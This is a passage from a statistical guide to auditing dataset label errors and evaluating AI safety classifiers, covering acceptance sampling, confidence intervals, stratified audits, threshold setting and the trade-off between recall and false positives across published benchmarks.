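7. Decide what to do, following a rule set in advance. The auditor might accept the batch, have annotators relabel it, or rewrite the instructions. Correcting only the errors in the sample achieves little. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain about five of them, and the other 45 will remain. AgentDrift's developers threw out an early version of their labelling protocol after an inspection found that fewer than one in ten labels on attacked runs were correct.

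### Why error-finding software gives a biased rate

Some programs look for labels that are probably wrong, for example by finding items on which a trained model confidently disagrees with the annotator. These programs are useful for repairing a dataset, but the items they pick are mislabeled more often than the rest, so the error rate among those items overestimates the rate for the whole dataset.

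Suppose a batch of 1,000 items has 50 wrong labels. A program picks out 100 suspicious items, and reviewers find that 30 of them are mislabeled. The error rate is 30% among the picked items but 5% in the whole batch. If the reviewers assume that those 30 are the only errors in the batch, they get a rate of 3%, which is too low because the program missed the other 20. They can conclude only that the batch has at least 30 errors.

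The program's picks can still contribute to an unbiased estimate if reviewers also check a random sample of the other items and weight each error by the inverse of its item's chance of selection. Suppose reviewers check all 100 suspicious items and a random 90 of the remaining 900. Each error among the 90 then counts as ten. If they find 30 errors among the suspicious items and two among the 90, the estimate is 30 + 2 × 10 = 50 errors, or 5% of all items. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this weighting. Its estimate stays unbiased even when the predictions that guide the selection are poor, as long as every unchecked item has some chance of selection.

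Estimates of the label error rate in TACRED, a dataset for extracting relations between people and organisations from text, vary widely. According to the 2023 survey, its creators inspected 300 items and estimated a rate of about 6.7%. Other researchers later reported about 50% from a smaller, biased sample. A third team checked every item and found 23.9%.

Sample size cannot explain the low first estimate, although the survey uses this case to argue for larger samples. A random sample of 300 with 20 errors gives a confidence interval of roughly 4% to 10%. If the true rate were 23.9%, the sample should contain about 72 errors. Either the 300 items were not a random sample or the two teams counted errors differently, and a larger sample would not have fixed either problem.

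### Exact intervals for a sample

Suppose a batch has *N* items, *M* of them with wrong labels, and an auditor inspects *n* items without inspecting any item twice. The number of errors in the sample, *X*, then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(*X* = *k*) = C(*M*, *k*) × C(*N* − *M*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The auditor knows *N*, *n* and *k*, the number of errors found, and wants to estimate *M*. Klie and colleagues recommend an exact interval based on this distribution. At the 95% level, the lower end is the smallest *M* that gives more than a 2.5% chance of finding *k* or more errors, and the upper end is the largest *M* that gives more than a 2.5% chance of finding *k* or fewer.

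For example, a random sample of 100 labels from a batch of 1,000 might contain five errors. If the batch had 17 wrong labels, the chance of finding five or more in the sample would be 2.1%, which is below the 2.5% cutoff for a 95% confidence interval. With 18 wrong labels it would be 2.7%, so the interval starts at 18. The chance of finding five or fewer would be 2.6% with 109 wrong labels and 2.4% with 110, so the interval ends at 109. The 95% confidence interval for the batch's error rate is therefore 1.8% to 10.9%.

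For a sample of 100, Klie and colleagues give the estimated error rate as 5% plus or minus 4 points. This is a fair approximation, though the exact interval extends further above 5% than below it. The auditor cannot tell whether the batch is a good one with 2% errors or a poor one with 10%. Doubling the sample to 200 reduces their margin to 2.75 points.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the error rate in the sample and *n* is the sample size. Klie and colleagues advise against it because it works badly when errors are rare. If the sample of 100 contains no errors, the Wald interval is 0% ± 0, but the exact interval runs up to 3.4%, so the batch could still have up to 34 wrong labels.

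The precision of an estimated error rate depends much more on the size of the sample than on the size of the batch. Five errors in a sample of 100 from a million items give a confidence interval of 1.6% to 11.3%, hardly wider than for a batch of 1,000. Checking a fixed percentage of the data, as some of the surveyed projects did, therefore wastes effort on large datasets and gives poor estimates for small ones. The 2023 survey advises inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. At a true error rate of 5%, a sample of 456 from a large dataset has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

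### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Annotation teams often work in batches and only need to know whether each batch is good enough. Acceptance sampling checks this without estimating the error rate precisely. The US military first used it to check equipment on delivery, and Klie and colleagues propose using it for labels.

The auditor chooses four numbers:

- *p*ₐ is an error rate that is clearly acceptable.
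- *p*ᵣ is a higher error rate that is clearly unacceptable.
- *α*, the producer's risk, is the largest tolerable chance of rejecting a batch whose error rate is *p*ₐ.
- *β*, the consumer's risk, is the largest tolerable chance of accepting a batch whose error rate is *p*ᵣ.

In single sampling, the auditor inspects *n* items and accepts the batch if at most *c* of them are wrong. The plan has to satisfy two inequalities:

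P(*X* ≤ *c*; *p*ₐ, *n*) ≥ 1 − *α*

P(*X* ≤ *c*; *p*ᵣ, *n*) ≤ *β*

A larger sample makes it harder for any batch to stay within the limit *c*, so the first inequality sets a maximum for *n* and the second sets a minimum. The search for a plan starts at *c* = 0. If the minimum is no greater than the maximum, the minimum is the sample size. Otherwise, *c* goes up by one and the search repeats.

Klie and colleagues' relaxed setting has *p*ₐ = 2%, *p*ᵣ = 5%, *α* = 5% and *β* = 20%. For a batch of 1,000, the search goes like this:

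| Errors allowed (*c*) | Largest sample that protects good batches | Smallest sample that catches bad batches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 31 | No plan |
| 5 | 140 | 153 | No plan |
| 6 | 178 | 175 | Inspect 175, accept up to 6 errors |

The strict setting has *p*ₐ = 1%, *p*ᵣ = 3%, *α* = 1% and *β* = 10%. The same search gives a sample of 360 with up to seven errors allowed.

Klie and colleagues print different plans, with 428 items for the strict setting and 425 for the relaxed one, each allowing up to eight errors. The strict plan is correct for a *β* of 5%, half the stated value. The relaxed plan also seems to contain a typing error, with 425 printed instead of 245. A sample of 245 would fit a *β* of 10%, again half the stated value, whereas a sample of 425 would reject about half of all batches with 2% errors. It is safer to calculate a plan than to copy one. Klie and colleagues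 provide a Python package for this, and the R package *AcceptanceSampling* also handles the hypergeometric case.

The recomputed relaxed plan treats batches of different quality as follows:

| True error rate in the batch | Chance that the plan accepts it |
|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 95.5% |
| 3% | 73.9% |
| 4% | 43.2% |
| 5% | 19.8% |
| 8% | 0.7% |

Klie and colleagues call the range between *p*ₐ and *p*ᵣ the indifference zone, because an auditor who chooses these values should be willing to either accept or reject a batch whose error rate falls within it. An evaluator who would be unhappy to accept a batch with 4% errors needs a lower *p*ᵣ and therefore a larger sample.

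### What beta means

Beta is the chance of accepting a batch whose error rate is at the unacceptable level, not the chance that an accepted batch is bad. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it this way in its statistics handbook. Klie and colleagues use the correct inequality, but in one sentence they wrongly say that an accepted batch has an error rate below *p*ₐ "with a chance of *β*".

The chance that an accepted batch is bad also depends on how many bad batches arrive. Suppose an annotation company delivers 90 batches with 2% errors and 10 with 5%. On average, the relaxed plan accepts about 86 of the better batches and two of the worse ones, so about 2% of the accepted batches are bad. If a careless company delivered 10 of the better batches and 90 of the worse ones, the plan would accept about 10 and 18 respectively. Then 65% of the accepted batches would be bad, although *β* is about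 20% in both cases.

### Stopping early

Double sampling lets the auditor stop early when a batch is clearly good or bad. In Klie and colleagues' relaxed plan, the auditor inspects 144 items, accepts the batch if at most three are wrong and rejects it if more than nine are. If four to nine are wrong, the auditor inspects another 144 and rejects the batch if the two samples together contain more than nine errors.

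A batch with 2% errors passes on the first sample 68% of the time, so the auditor inspects about 190 items on average. Single sampling with a similar *β* requires inspecting 245. For a batch with 4% errors, the average rises to about 260 because the auditor usually has to draw a second sample.

Sequential sampling carries this idea further and makes a decision after every item. It compares how likely the results so far would be at the two error rates. After *n* items with *d* errors, the ratio is:

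*R* = (*p*ᵣ / *p*ₐ)^*d* × ((1 − *p*ᵣ) / (1 − *p*ₐ))^(*n* − *d*)

In the standard version for large batches, the auditor accepts when *R* falls to *β* / (1 − *α*) and rejects when it rises to (1 − *β*) / *α*. With the relaxed values, the auditor can accept after 51 items if all are correct. Each error postpones acceptance by about 30 items. Four errors among the first 32 items are enough to reject the batch.

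*R* can stay between the two limits for a long time when a batch is in the indifference zone. Klie and colleagues therefore use the sample size and limit for single sampling as a stopping rule, which they call curtailment.

They tested the methods on two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted, running 1,000 simulated audits for each setting. CoNLL 2003, which contains news text with labelled names, has errors in 217 of 3,380 sentences (6.42%), and the audits rejected it almost every time. IMDB, which contains film reviews labelled as positive or negative, has 499 errors in 24,799 items (2.01%). Most audits accepted it in the relaxed setting. In the strict setting, its error rate lies in the indifference zone, and the results were mixed.

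The table shows the average number of items inspected. The sample size for an interval depends on the error rate the auditor assumes beforehand, so the last row gives a range.

| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sampling | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Curtailed sequential sampling | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Confidence interval | 803–1,389 | 288–443 | 992–1,993 | 260–501 |

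Klie and colleagues conclude that acceptance sampling can save up to half of the inspections. In the table, the savings for CoNLL are even larger because a very bad batch fails after few inspections. But single sampling does not always save inspections. On IMDB in the relaxed setting, it needed 305 items, more than the lower figure for an interval.

The intervals in this comparison estimate the error rate to within 1 point in the strict setting and 2 points in the relaxed one. Acceptance sampling only determines whether to accept or reject a batch, so it suits a team that has to decide each week whether to send a batch back. An evaluator who wants to publish an error rate, or use one to adjust a classifier's score, needs the interval.

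If an auditor calculates an ordinary 95% interval after every item and stops when the result looks good, the interval is less reliable than 95%, because each calculation is another chance to miss the true rate. Lin and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the auditor calculates them. On 33,403 species labels from wildlife cameras in Kenya, their method needed a median of 814 randomly chosen checks to reach a margin of 2 points. When it also directed reviewers towards the most uncertain groups of labels, it needed 603. However, being able to stop at any time can require more checks. On a set of image labels, their method needed 1,394, compared with 748 for an approximate interval with a fixed sample size.

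### Checking individual annotators

A batch with an acceptable error rate can still include one careless annotator's work. To find careless annotators, a reviewer can check a random sample of each annotator's labels, ideally without knowing who made them.

Suppose a project has ten annotators. The reviewer checks 30 items from each and flags anyone with four or more errors. This is a small acceptance sampling plan applied to annotators instead of batches. An annotator who gets 5% of labels wrong has about a 6% chance of being flagged, and one who gets 20% wrong has about an 88% chance.

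The risk of a false flag is low for one annotator, but the reviewer is judging ten. If all ten have a 5% error rate, the chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.939¹⁰, or about 47%, so a manager who dismissed everyone with four or more errors would often lose a good annotator. Four errors in 30 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 4% to 31%.

To remedy this, the reviewer could check 60 new items from each flagged annotator and act only if at least seven are wrong. The count has to exclude the first 30 items, because they are the reason the annotator was flagged.

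| Annotator's true error rate | Flagged in the first check | Flagged in both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 35% | 14% |
| 20% | 88% | 85% |

With the follow-up, the chance of wrongly acting against at least one of ten good annotators falls from 47% to about 2%. The reviewer checks 300 items in the first round but only 60 more for each annotator flagged. Neither round reliably detects an annotator with a 10% error rate, and doing so would take a larger first sample.

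Annotators' error counts are comparable only if their items are similarly difficult. Someone who labels mostly borderline harassment will make more mistakes than a colleague who labels obvious spam. Before blaming one person, the reviewer should also check whether most of the team makes the same mistake, as happened with the piracy requests in Berlin and Swanda's study.

A project manager can monitor annotators with less work by hiding test items with known labels in the normal queue and tracking how each annotator does on them. No reviewer has to check the answers, so the manager can find problems within a day. Only 9% of the papers in the 2023 survey reported using such test items.

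Hidden items have weaknesses too. Managers tend to choose clear cases because the correct answer has to be beyond dispute, so annotators may do better on them than on ordinary work. Annotators may also learn to recognise items they see repeatedly. And because hidden items are not a random sample of the batch, the score on them does not estimate the batch's error rate. They work best for catching problems early, between random audits.

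### Sampling by label and by category

A simple random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose a test set has 10,000 items, 9,000 labelled harmless and 1,000 labelled harmful. A random sample of 200 would include only about 20 with the harmful label. An auditor who wants to check both labels can draw a separate random sample from each group, a method called stratified sampling.

Suppose the auditor draws 100 items labeled harmless and 100 labeled harmful, and finds one wrong label in the first group and six in the second. Together, that is 7 errors in 200, or 3.5%, but this overstates the error rate because harmful labels make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the test set. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the test set gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%.

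The single error among the harmless labels deserves the most attention. One error in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.4%, which in a group of 9,000 would mean almost 500 harmful items labelled harmless, compared with the 1,000 items labelled harmful. To estimate the overall error rate, Lin and colleagues allocate checks in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors. In this example, the harmless group would get about 158 of the 200 checks.

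Evaluators also need separate error rates for different kinds of mistakes because their consequences differ. In Lin and colleagues' wildlife data, the original labels gave a biodiversity score of 8.16, and the experts' corrections reduced it to 4.94. Mistaking cattle for lions raises such a score much more than confusing two common antelopes. In a safety test set, labelling a harmful item harmless distorts different metrics from labelling a harmless item harmful, so an evaluator who knows only the total error rate cannot adjust a score correctly.

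An auditor may take extra items from a group that is likely to contain errors, provided the weighting corrects for this. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) checked 90 of 1,400 labels describing whether the materials for a set of cybersecurity tasks were consistent. Two people reviewed each label blind, and the final decisions changed two labels. The sample took extra items from the categories with reported inconsistencies, so 2 / 90, or 2.2%, does not estimate the error rate among all 1,400. It also left out 107 difficult cases that experts had already settled. The paper rightly says that its result does not put a limit on the errors in the full set.

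Stratifying by content category requires auditing many more items because each category needs its own adequate sample. If the true error rate is 5%, estimating it to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 456 items per category, or 6,840 items across 15 categories.

### The SafeAtlas-VL audit

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a dataset for training safety classifiers that handle images. The dataset has about 1.5 million items in 15 categories of harm. Each item is an image, an image with a user's request, or an image with a request and a reply.

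In the main audit, reviewers checked 100 images from each of 15 categories, plus one request and one reply linked to each image. Of these 4,500 items, 94.3% were labeled correctly. If the checks were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points, giving a range of 93.6% to 95.0%.

The 4,500 checks were not independent. The software generated each request and reply from an image and its category. If the category was wrong for the image, it was probably wrong for the request and the reply too, so one mistake could count as three errors. The standard adjustment divides the number of checks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of linked checks in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 3 and a perfect correlation, the 4,500 checks provide only as much information as 1,500 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 1.2 percentage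 points.

This is a minor correction to the overall figure. Whether failures are counted by check or by image matters more. About 257 of the 4,500 checks failed. If every affected image failed all three of its checks, the failures would affect about 86 of the 1,500 images, or 5.7%. If no image failed more than one, they would affect 257 images, or 17%. The 94.3% pass rate is compatible with both, and a developer who trains a classifier on linked images, requests and replies would want to know which is closer to the truth.

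The audit's estimates are much less precise for any single category. If six of a category's 100 images have an error, the interval for that category runs from 2.2% to 12.6%. Counting the linked requests and replies as separate evidence would narrow it to roughly 3% to 9%, but that is justified only if their errors are unrelated. One category could also be much worse than the average. If fourteen categories had error rates of 4% and one had 30%, the average would be 5.7%.

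Ranking the categories by their results would be unreliable as well. If every category had the same true error rate of 5.7%, there would still be about a 60% chance that at least one of the 15 samples of 100 images contained ten or more errors. A developer who saw 10% errors in one category might spend weeks repairing labels that were no worse than the others. As with flagged annotators, it makes sense to draw a new sample from that category first.

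The overall figure of 94.3% is an unweighted average across categories, because each category contributes 100 images regardless of its size in the dataset. It can differ from the rate for the whole dataset if the categories vary in both size and error rate. Weighting each category's rate by its size would give an estimate for the whole dataset.

The reviewers judged whether the image, request and reply fitted the assigned category, whether the request related to the image, and whether the reply addressed both. They did not check the safety labels. The audit also took place before the dataset was final. Wang and colleagues used the results to improve their prompts and filters, so the final data may well be better than 94.3%, but the audit did not measure it.

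The safety labels have five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. For requests and replies, they combine the verdicts of three existing safety classifiers. In a separate study, five people assigned levels to 600 items, and Wang and colleagues took the most common answer as the reference. The dataset's original labels matched the reference exactly on 52.5% of the items and came within one level on 83.8%. People often disagree about neighbouring levels, so many of the one-level differences may be defensible. But about one label in six was at least two levels away from the reference.

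*ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, had a similar problem with detailed labels. Graduate students reviewed every item before release, so their findings have no sampling error. They changed few of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but found that automatic filtering had not made the detailed labels reliable enough to publish. An audit of only the safe-or-unsafe labels would have missed this.

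## Scoring a classifier on a labelled test set

After auditing the labels, an evaluator can run the classifier on the test items and count its mistakes. It is best to decide what to count before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to keep whichever way of counting gives the best score.

### Prompts and replies

Chatbots refuse many harmful requests, so a harmful prompt often has a harmless reply. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares the labels of prompts with those of whole exchanges, using 42,000 exchanges with seven chatbot models. Only 1.5% to 3.1% of replies from the Qwen and Llama models were harmful. In a sample of 1,050 exchanges, the two labels matched 57% to 63% of the time, depending on who labelled the exchange. Of the prompts, 509 received a harmful reply from at least one model, but only 18 received one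 from all seven.

Prompts and replies need separate labels and scores. When a model refuses a harmful prompt, an evaluator who reused the prompt's label for the reply would penalize the classifier for correctly labelling the refusal safe.

A pooled score can also hide a difference in skill. In *TRACE*, the classifier PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless ones, one of the better balances of the two error rates among the 18 classifiers tested. But its F1 fell as low as 15% on the chatbots' written reasoning and 30% on their final replies. Some of the drop may come from a smaller share of harmful items, which lowers F1 even if the classifier's skill is unchanged.

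A classifier can also score higher on replies than on prompts. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a small policy-reading classifier built on one of Mistral's language models. In Indonesian, the classifier's F1 was 55.5% on prompts and 94.1% on replies. Most of the other classifiers also did much better on the Indonesian replies, so the replies were probably easier to classify or more often harmful. Even so, a single figure for Indonesian would hide the weak result on prompts.

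### Setting the threshold

Shieldstral receives a text and a question about it, such as whether it promotes violence, and answers "yes" or "no". Its score comes from the model's raw values for those two words, *y* and *n*:

*s* = exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*))

Calvi and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, a natural default that may not suit an operator who cares much more about one kind of mistake than the other.

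Suppose an operator will accept flags on 2% of harmless messages. The evaluator scores 1,000 harmless items from a validation set, which is separate from the test set, and picks the threshold that flags 20 of them. If the classifier then flags 27 of 1,000 harmless test items at that same threshold, the evaluator should publish 2.7%. Adjusting the threshold until the test also gives 2% would leave no fresh items to check the new threshold on.

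The same method makes comparisons between classifiers fairer. The evaluator sets each threshold so that every classifier flags the same share of harmless validation items, then compares recall on the test set. Comparing recall at default thresholds partly measures how cautious each developer chose to be.

### Ranking classifiers by recall

Harsh and colleagues ranked their 14 classifiers by recall, which they call the critical metric for safety because missing harmful content is worse than flagging harmless content. They assumed this before comparing the classifiers, though they present it as a finding in their abstract. A classifier that flagged every text would have come first, with a recall of 100%. It would also have had an F1 of 0.71, higher than eight of the 14, because 54.7% of the benchmark's items are harmful.

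The main results do not include false positive rates, but the published recall and precision are enough to calculate them:

| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as a flag | 84.0% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 7% |
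| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 24.9% | 7% |

The classifier with the highest recall wrongly flagged almost half of the safe texts. Nemotron Safety caught more harmful texts than WildGuard and wrongly flagged fewer safe ones, so it is better on this benchmark whether an operator cares more about catching harmful texts or about not flagging safe ones. Qwen3Guard in its lenient setting likewise did better on both measures than ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard.

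These false positive rates are probably much higher than ordinary users would experience. All the safe items got their labels from Perspective API scores, and about 79% of them scored between 0.3 and the 0.5 cutoff, so most are borderline texts rather than questions about holidays or homework.

Harsh and colleagues defend counting "controversial" as a flag, arguing that catching another 37% of the harmful content outweighs the extra false positives. On their benchmark, the stricter setting catches about 16,000 more harmful texts and wrongly flags about 14,000 more safe ones. Many operators would accept that trade, but it becomes much worse when harmful messages are rare. If only 1% of 100,000 messages were harmful and the rates stayed the same, the stricter setting would catch 372 more harmful messages and flag about 39,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 100 for each extra catch. Even if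 the increase in the false positive rate were 20 times smaller on ordinary messages, there would still be about five false flags for each extra catch.

Those false flags might include a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's murder scene. Harsh and colleagues may be right that missing one threat is worse than blocking one harmless question, but an operator also has to consider how many more harmless questions the classifier blocks for each extra threat it catches. Ranking by recall makes more sense when a flag only sends the item to a second, more careful check, or when a miss is exceptionally serious, as with child sexual abuse material.

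*Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests classifiers on several kinds of media, also warns that a classifier can get a high safety score by flagging content indiscriminately. It therefore scores safety, utility and reliability together.

### Two opposite ways to fail

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven existing safety datasets into one test. Each dataset contributes about 200 items, and every general-purpose model answers the same question of whether to flag an item. Roughly half of the items from each dataset are harmful, so missing a harmful item and flagging a harmless one carry about equal weight.

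| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 53.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 86.4% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 85.6% |

Llama and OLMo both have poor accuracy, Llama because it flags harmless material and OLMo because it misses harmful material. For example, Llama flagged a sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents, while OLMo passed a sentence that called for excluding disabled children from public schools but contained no slur. Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini have almost the same accuracy, but gpt-5.4-mini misses more than twice as much harmful material and flags about half as much harmless material.

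Four dedicated safety classifiers were tested on all the datasets except the one of moral judgments, which falls outside their purpose. They wrongly flagged between 4% and 19% of harmless items, compared with an average of 33% for the six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison. Without Llama-3.1-8B, that average drops to about 23%. The dedicated classifiers missed between 11% (WildGuard) and 50% (ShieldGemma) of harmful items, though WildGuard had an advantage because its training data overlapped with one of the datasets.

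The figures also depend on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama's false positive rate on XSTest's alarming but harmless questions fell from 97% to 33%. On the moral judgments, the share of harmful items OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%. The 85% and 54% in the headline result therefore describe these models with one particular prompt. Most of the models are also small and old by late-2026 standards, so the results are more useful for seeing how models fail than for choosing one.

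To choose between models, Hu calculates an average cost per item:

*R* = (1 − *π*) × *FA* + *π* × *λ* × *Miss*

*π* is the prevalence of harmful content, *FA* is the false positive rate, *Miss* is the share of harmful items missed, and *λ* is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive. At a prevalence of 1% and with *λ* = 10, the expected loss per item is 0.15 for OLMo and 0.19 for Qwen2.5-32B, so OLMo is the recommended classifier for this case in Hu's chart.

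However, the chart leaves out flagging nothing, which would give a loss of only 0.10. At this prevalence, flagging nothing has a lower loss than any of the six general-purpose models until a miss is about 20 times as bad as a false positive. Beyond that point, Qwen2.5-32B has a lower loss than OLMo, so OLMo is never the best choice. The break-even point would be lower on real traffic, where harmless messages are easier to recognise. Still, anyone who uses such a formula should include "flag nothing" and "flag everything" as options, because a classifier with a higher loss than both is not worth running.

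### Intervals and paired comparisons

Recall and the false positive rate each need a confidence interval, and the two intervals can differ a lot in width. In the example from the first section, the classifier caught 80 of 100 harmful items and flagged 45 of 900 harmless ones. The 95% interval is about 71% to 87% for recall and 3.8% to 6.6% for the false positive rate. Adding more harmless items would not narrow the interval for recall.

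F1 scores and averages over several datasets have no simple formula for a confidence interval, so evaluators can use the bootstrap. They draw items from the test set at random, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, and recalculate the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. Hu used 2,000 repetitions. If several items come from the same conversation, their errors are linked, so the evaluator should draw whole conversations rather than single items.

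When two classifiers are run on the same items, checking whether their intervals overlap wastes information. Only the items on which they differ can show which is better. Suppose classifier A catches 80 of 100 harmful items and B catches 86. If B catches everything that A catches plus six more, equally good classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time by chance. But if A alone catches 12 items and B alone catches 18, the probability is about 36%. Recall differs by six points in both cases, but the evidence that B is better is much weaker in the second. This check requires each classifier's decision on every item, which Hu has published.

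### How an average hides a weak category

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of 900 fraud items and 40% of 100 self-harm items. It catches 855 + 40 = 895 of the 1,000 harmful items, so its pooled recall is 89.5%. Averaging the two categories' recall gives 67.5%. Pooled recall is the chance that the classifier catches a harmful item picked at random from this test set, while the category average gives self-harm the same weight as fraud even though it is rarer.

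Some evaluators use averages that weak results pull down more. HiveTrace, which publishes a leaderboard of classifiers, takes the harmonic mean of scores on related datasets and then the geometric mean across groups of datasets. In the example above, the geometric mean of the two categories is 61.6% and the harmonic mean is 56.3%. Both make a weak category easier to notice, but identifying it requires a table of recall by category. The table should include the number of items in each category, since this affects how precise the recall estimate is. With 100 self-harm items, the confidence interval around a recall of 40% runs from about 31% to 50%.

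The 14-classifier benchmark is even more imbalanced, as only 173 of its 43,393 harmful items concern suicide and self-harm. A classifier that missed all 173 would lose at most 0.4 percentage points of overall recall. Small categories also make rankings unreliable. MD-Judge ranks first on suicide and self-harm with a recall of 99.4%, ahead of Qwen3Guard with 97.7%, but the difference is only three items.

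The results by category differ from the overall ranking. EthicalEye, a small classifier that ranked eighth overall, had the best recall on profanity (92.3%) and harassment (89.5%) but caught only 18.6% of violent content. Threats were the hardest category, with an average recall of 43%, compared with 78% for suicide and self-harm. An operator who picks a classifier by its overall rank could easily choose one that does poorly on the category that matters most to them.

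False positives are harder to divide by category, because a harmless item has no harm category in its reference label. An evaluator can count them by the category that the classifier wrongly assigned, or tag harmless items by topic, such as medicine or history. With topic tags, the evaluator can calculate a false positive rate for each group of users. Without them, the evaluator may know that a classifier blocks 3% of harmless messages but not that most of the blocked messages come from medical staff.

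### Wrong categories and several categories

A classifier can correctly flag an item but give it the wrong category. Suppose that, of 100 fraud items, it labels 70 as fraud, labels 20 as some other violation and passes 10. It caught 90% of the fraud items but identified only 70% as fraud. If the operator blocks every kind of violation in the same way, the 20 category errors do little harm. But if self-harm messages lead to a crisis line and threats lead to a security team, someone can get the wrong help because of a category error. Evaluators should therefore report both figures.

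Majumdar and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement when they compared two models on Bluesky posts. Qwen3.5 often labelled adult content "porn" when gemma4 labelled it "sexual" or "figurative", but both models flagged it. Qwen3.5 also often labelled posts safe when gemma4 labelled them "rude", and this disagreement changes whether the platform acts.

Many items belong to more than one category, which is presumably why the category counts in the 14-classifier benchmark add up to 78,380 although it has only 43,393 harmful items. Evaluators usually score each category as a separate yes-or-no question. Suppose a message threatens someone and uses a racial slur, and the classifier returns only "hate speech". The message counts as a success for overall detection and for hate speech, but as a miss for threats. If the evaluator instead requires an exact match on the full set of categories, the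 whole message counts as a failure.

OpenAI's multi-policy test of gpt-oss-safeguard, described earlier, also used exact matching. The larger model scored 46.3%, but it could still have been right about most of its individual decisions. A classifier that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent mistakes, would get all seven right only 48% of the time. The exact-match score is useful to an operator who needs a complete and correct list of violations, but one who only needs to know whether to block something needs the results for each policy.

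### When the classifier and the test use different taxonomies

In Hu's test, ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in the broad BeaverTails dataset. Whether items outside a classifier's policy should count as misses depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose 700 of 1,000 harmful items fall under a classifier's taxonomy, and it catches 630 of those and 30 of the other 300. Its recall is 90% within its taxonomy and 66% overall. A developer trying to improve the model needs the first figure, but a buyer whose policy forbids all 1,000 items needs the second, because users will see the missed items whether or not the taxonomy covers them.

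The policy in the prompt can affect a classifier's score as much as the choice of model. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a paper on Google's image classifier, reports that a competitor, LlavaGuard, had an F1 of 63.0% on sexual content with its original policy and 80.0% with ShieldGemma 2's policy. Most of the gain came from precision, which rose from 47.6% to 67.2%. ShieldGemma 2's own F1 was 88.6%, so its lead shrank from about 26 points to about 9 when both models used the same policy. The developers also relabelled images from an outside dataset to fit their policy, which removed many of the items originally marked harmful. Without the relabelling, classifiers would have lost points for allowing images that the policy permits.

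Giving a classifier the right policy does not always help. On random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, while the general-purpose model it was built from had 0.44. The gap remained when Majumdar and colleagues gave Llama Guard the platform's full policy, apparently because its safety training had made it worse at following a different set of rules.

*GuardSet-X* (2025) compares 19 classifiers on items tied to written policies from several domains. Most had very uneven F1 scores across risk categories, which the paper attributes to limited coverage of specialist domains. Newer models covered more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on common ones. An operator upgrading to a new version should therefore compare the old and new results for each category already in use, since the overall score can rise while scores in some of those categories fall.

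Calvi and colleagues designed a test of how well a classifier adapts to new categories. They wrote a taxonomy of 52 narrow categories, different from the one they had used in training. For each category, a language model wrote some texts that belonged to it and some that belonged to a closely related category. For example, when asked whether a text involves physical violence, the classifier has to answer "yes" for a description of an assault and "no" for a description of a kidnapping. Both texts are harmful, so a classifier that only detects harm will get the kidnapping text wrong.

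This test is difficult for classifiers with a fixed taxonomy. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 97.8% on the promotion of suicide and 90.3% on hacking, but 0% on kidnapping and on health risks. A classifier with 14 broad categories cannot give separate answers to 52 narrow questions, so these zeros are little evidence of whether it would flag the texts as harmful. Classifiers that read a policy did much better. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an overall F1 of 94.1%, and Shieldstral had 91.3% while answering in a single word, which is much faster than writing out its reasoning. Averages hid weak results for these classifiers too. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 96.0% on hate and harassment overall but 65.0% on the subcategory of attacks against groups.

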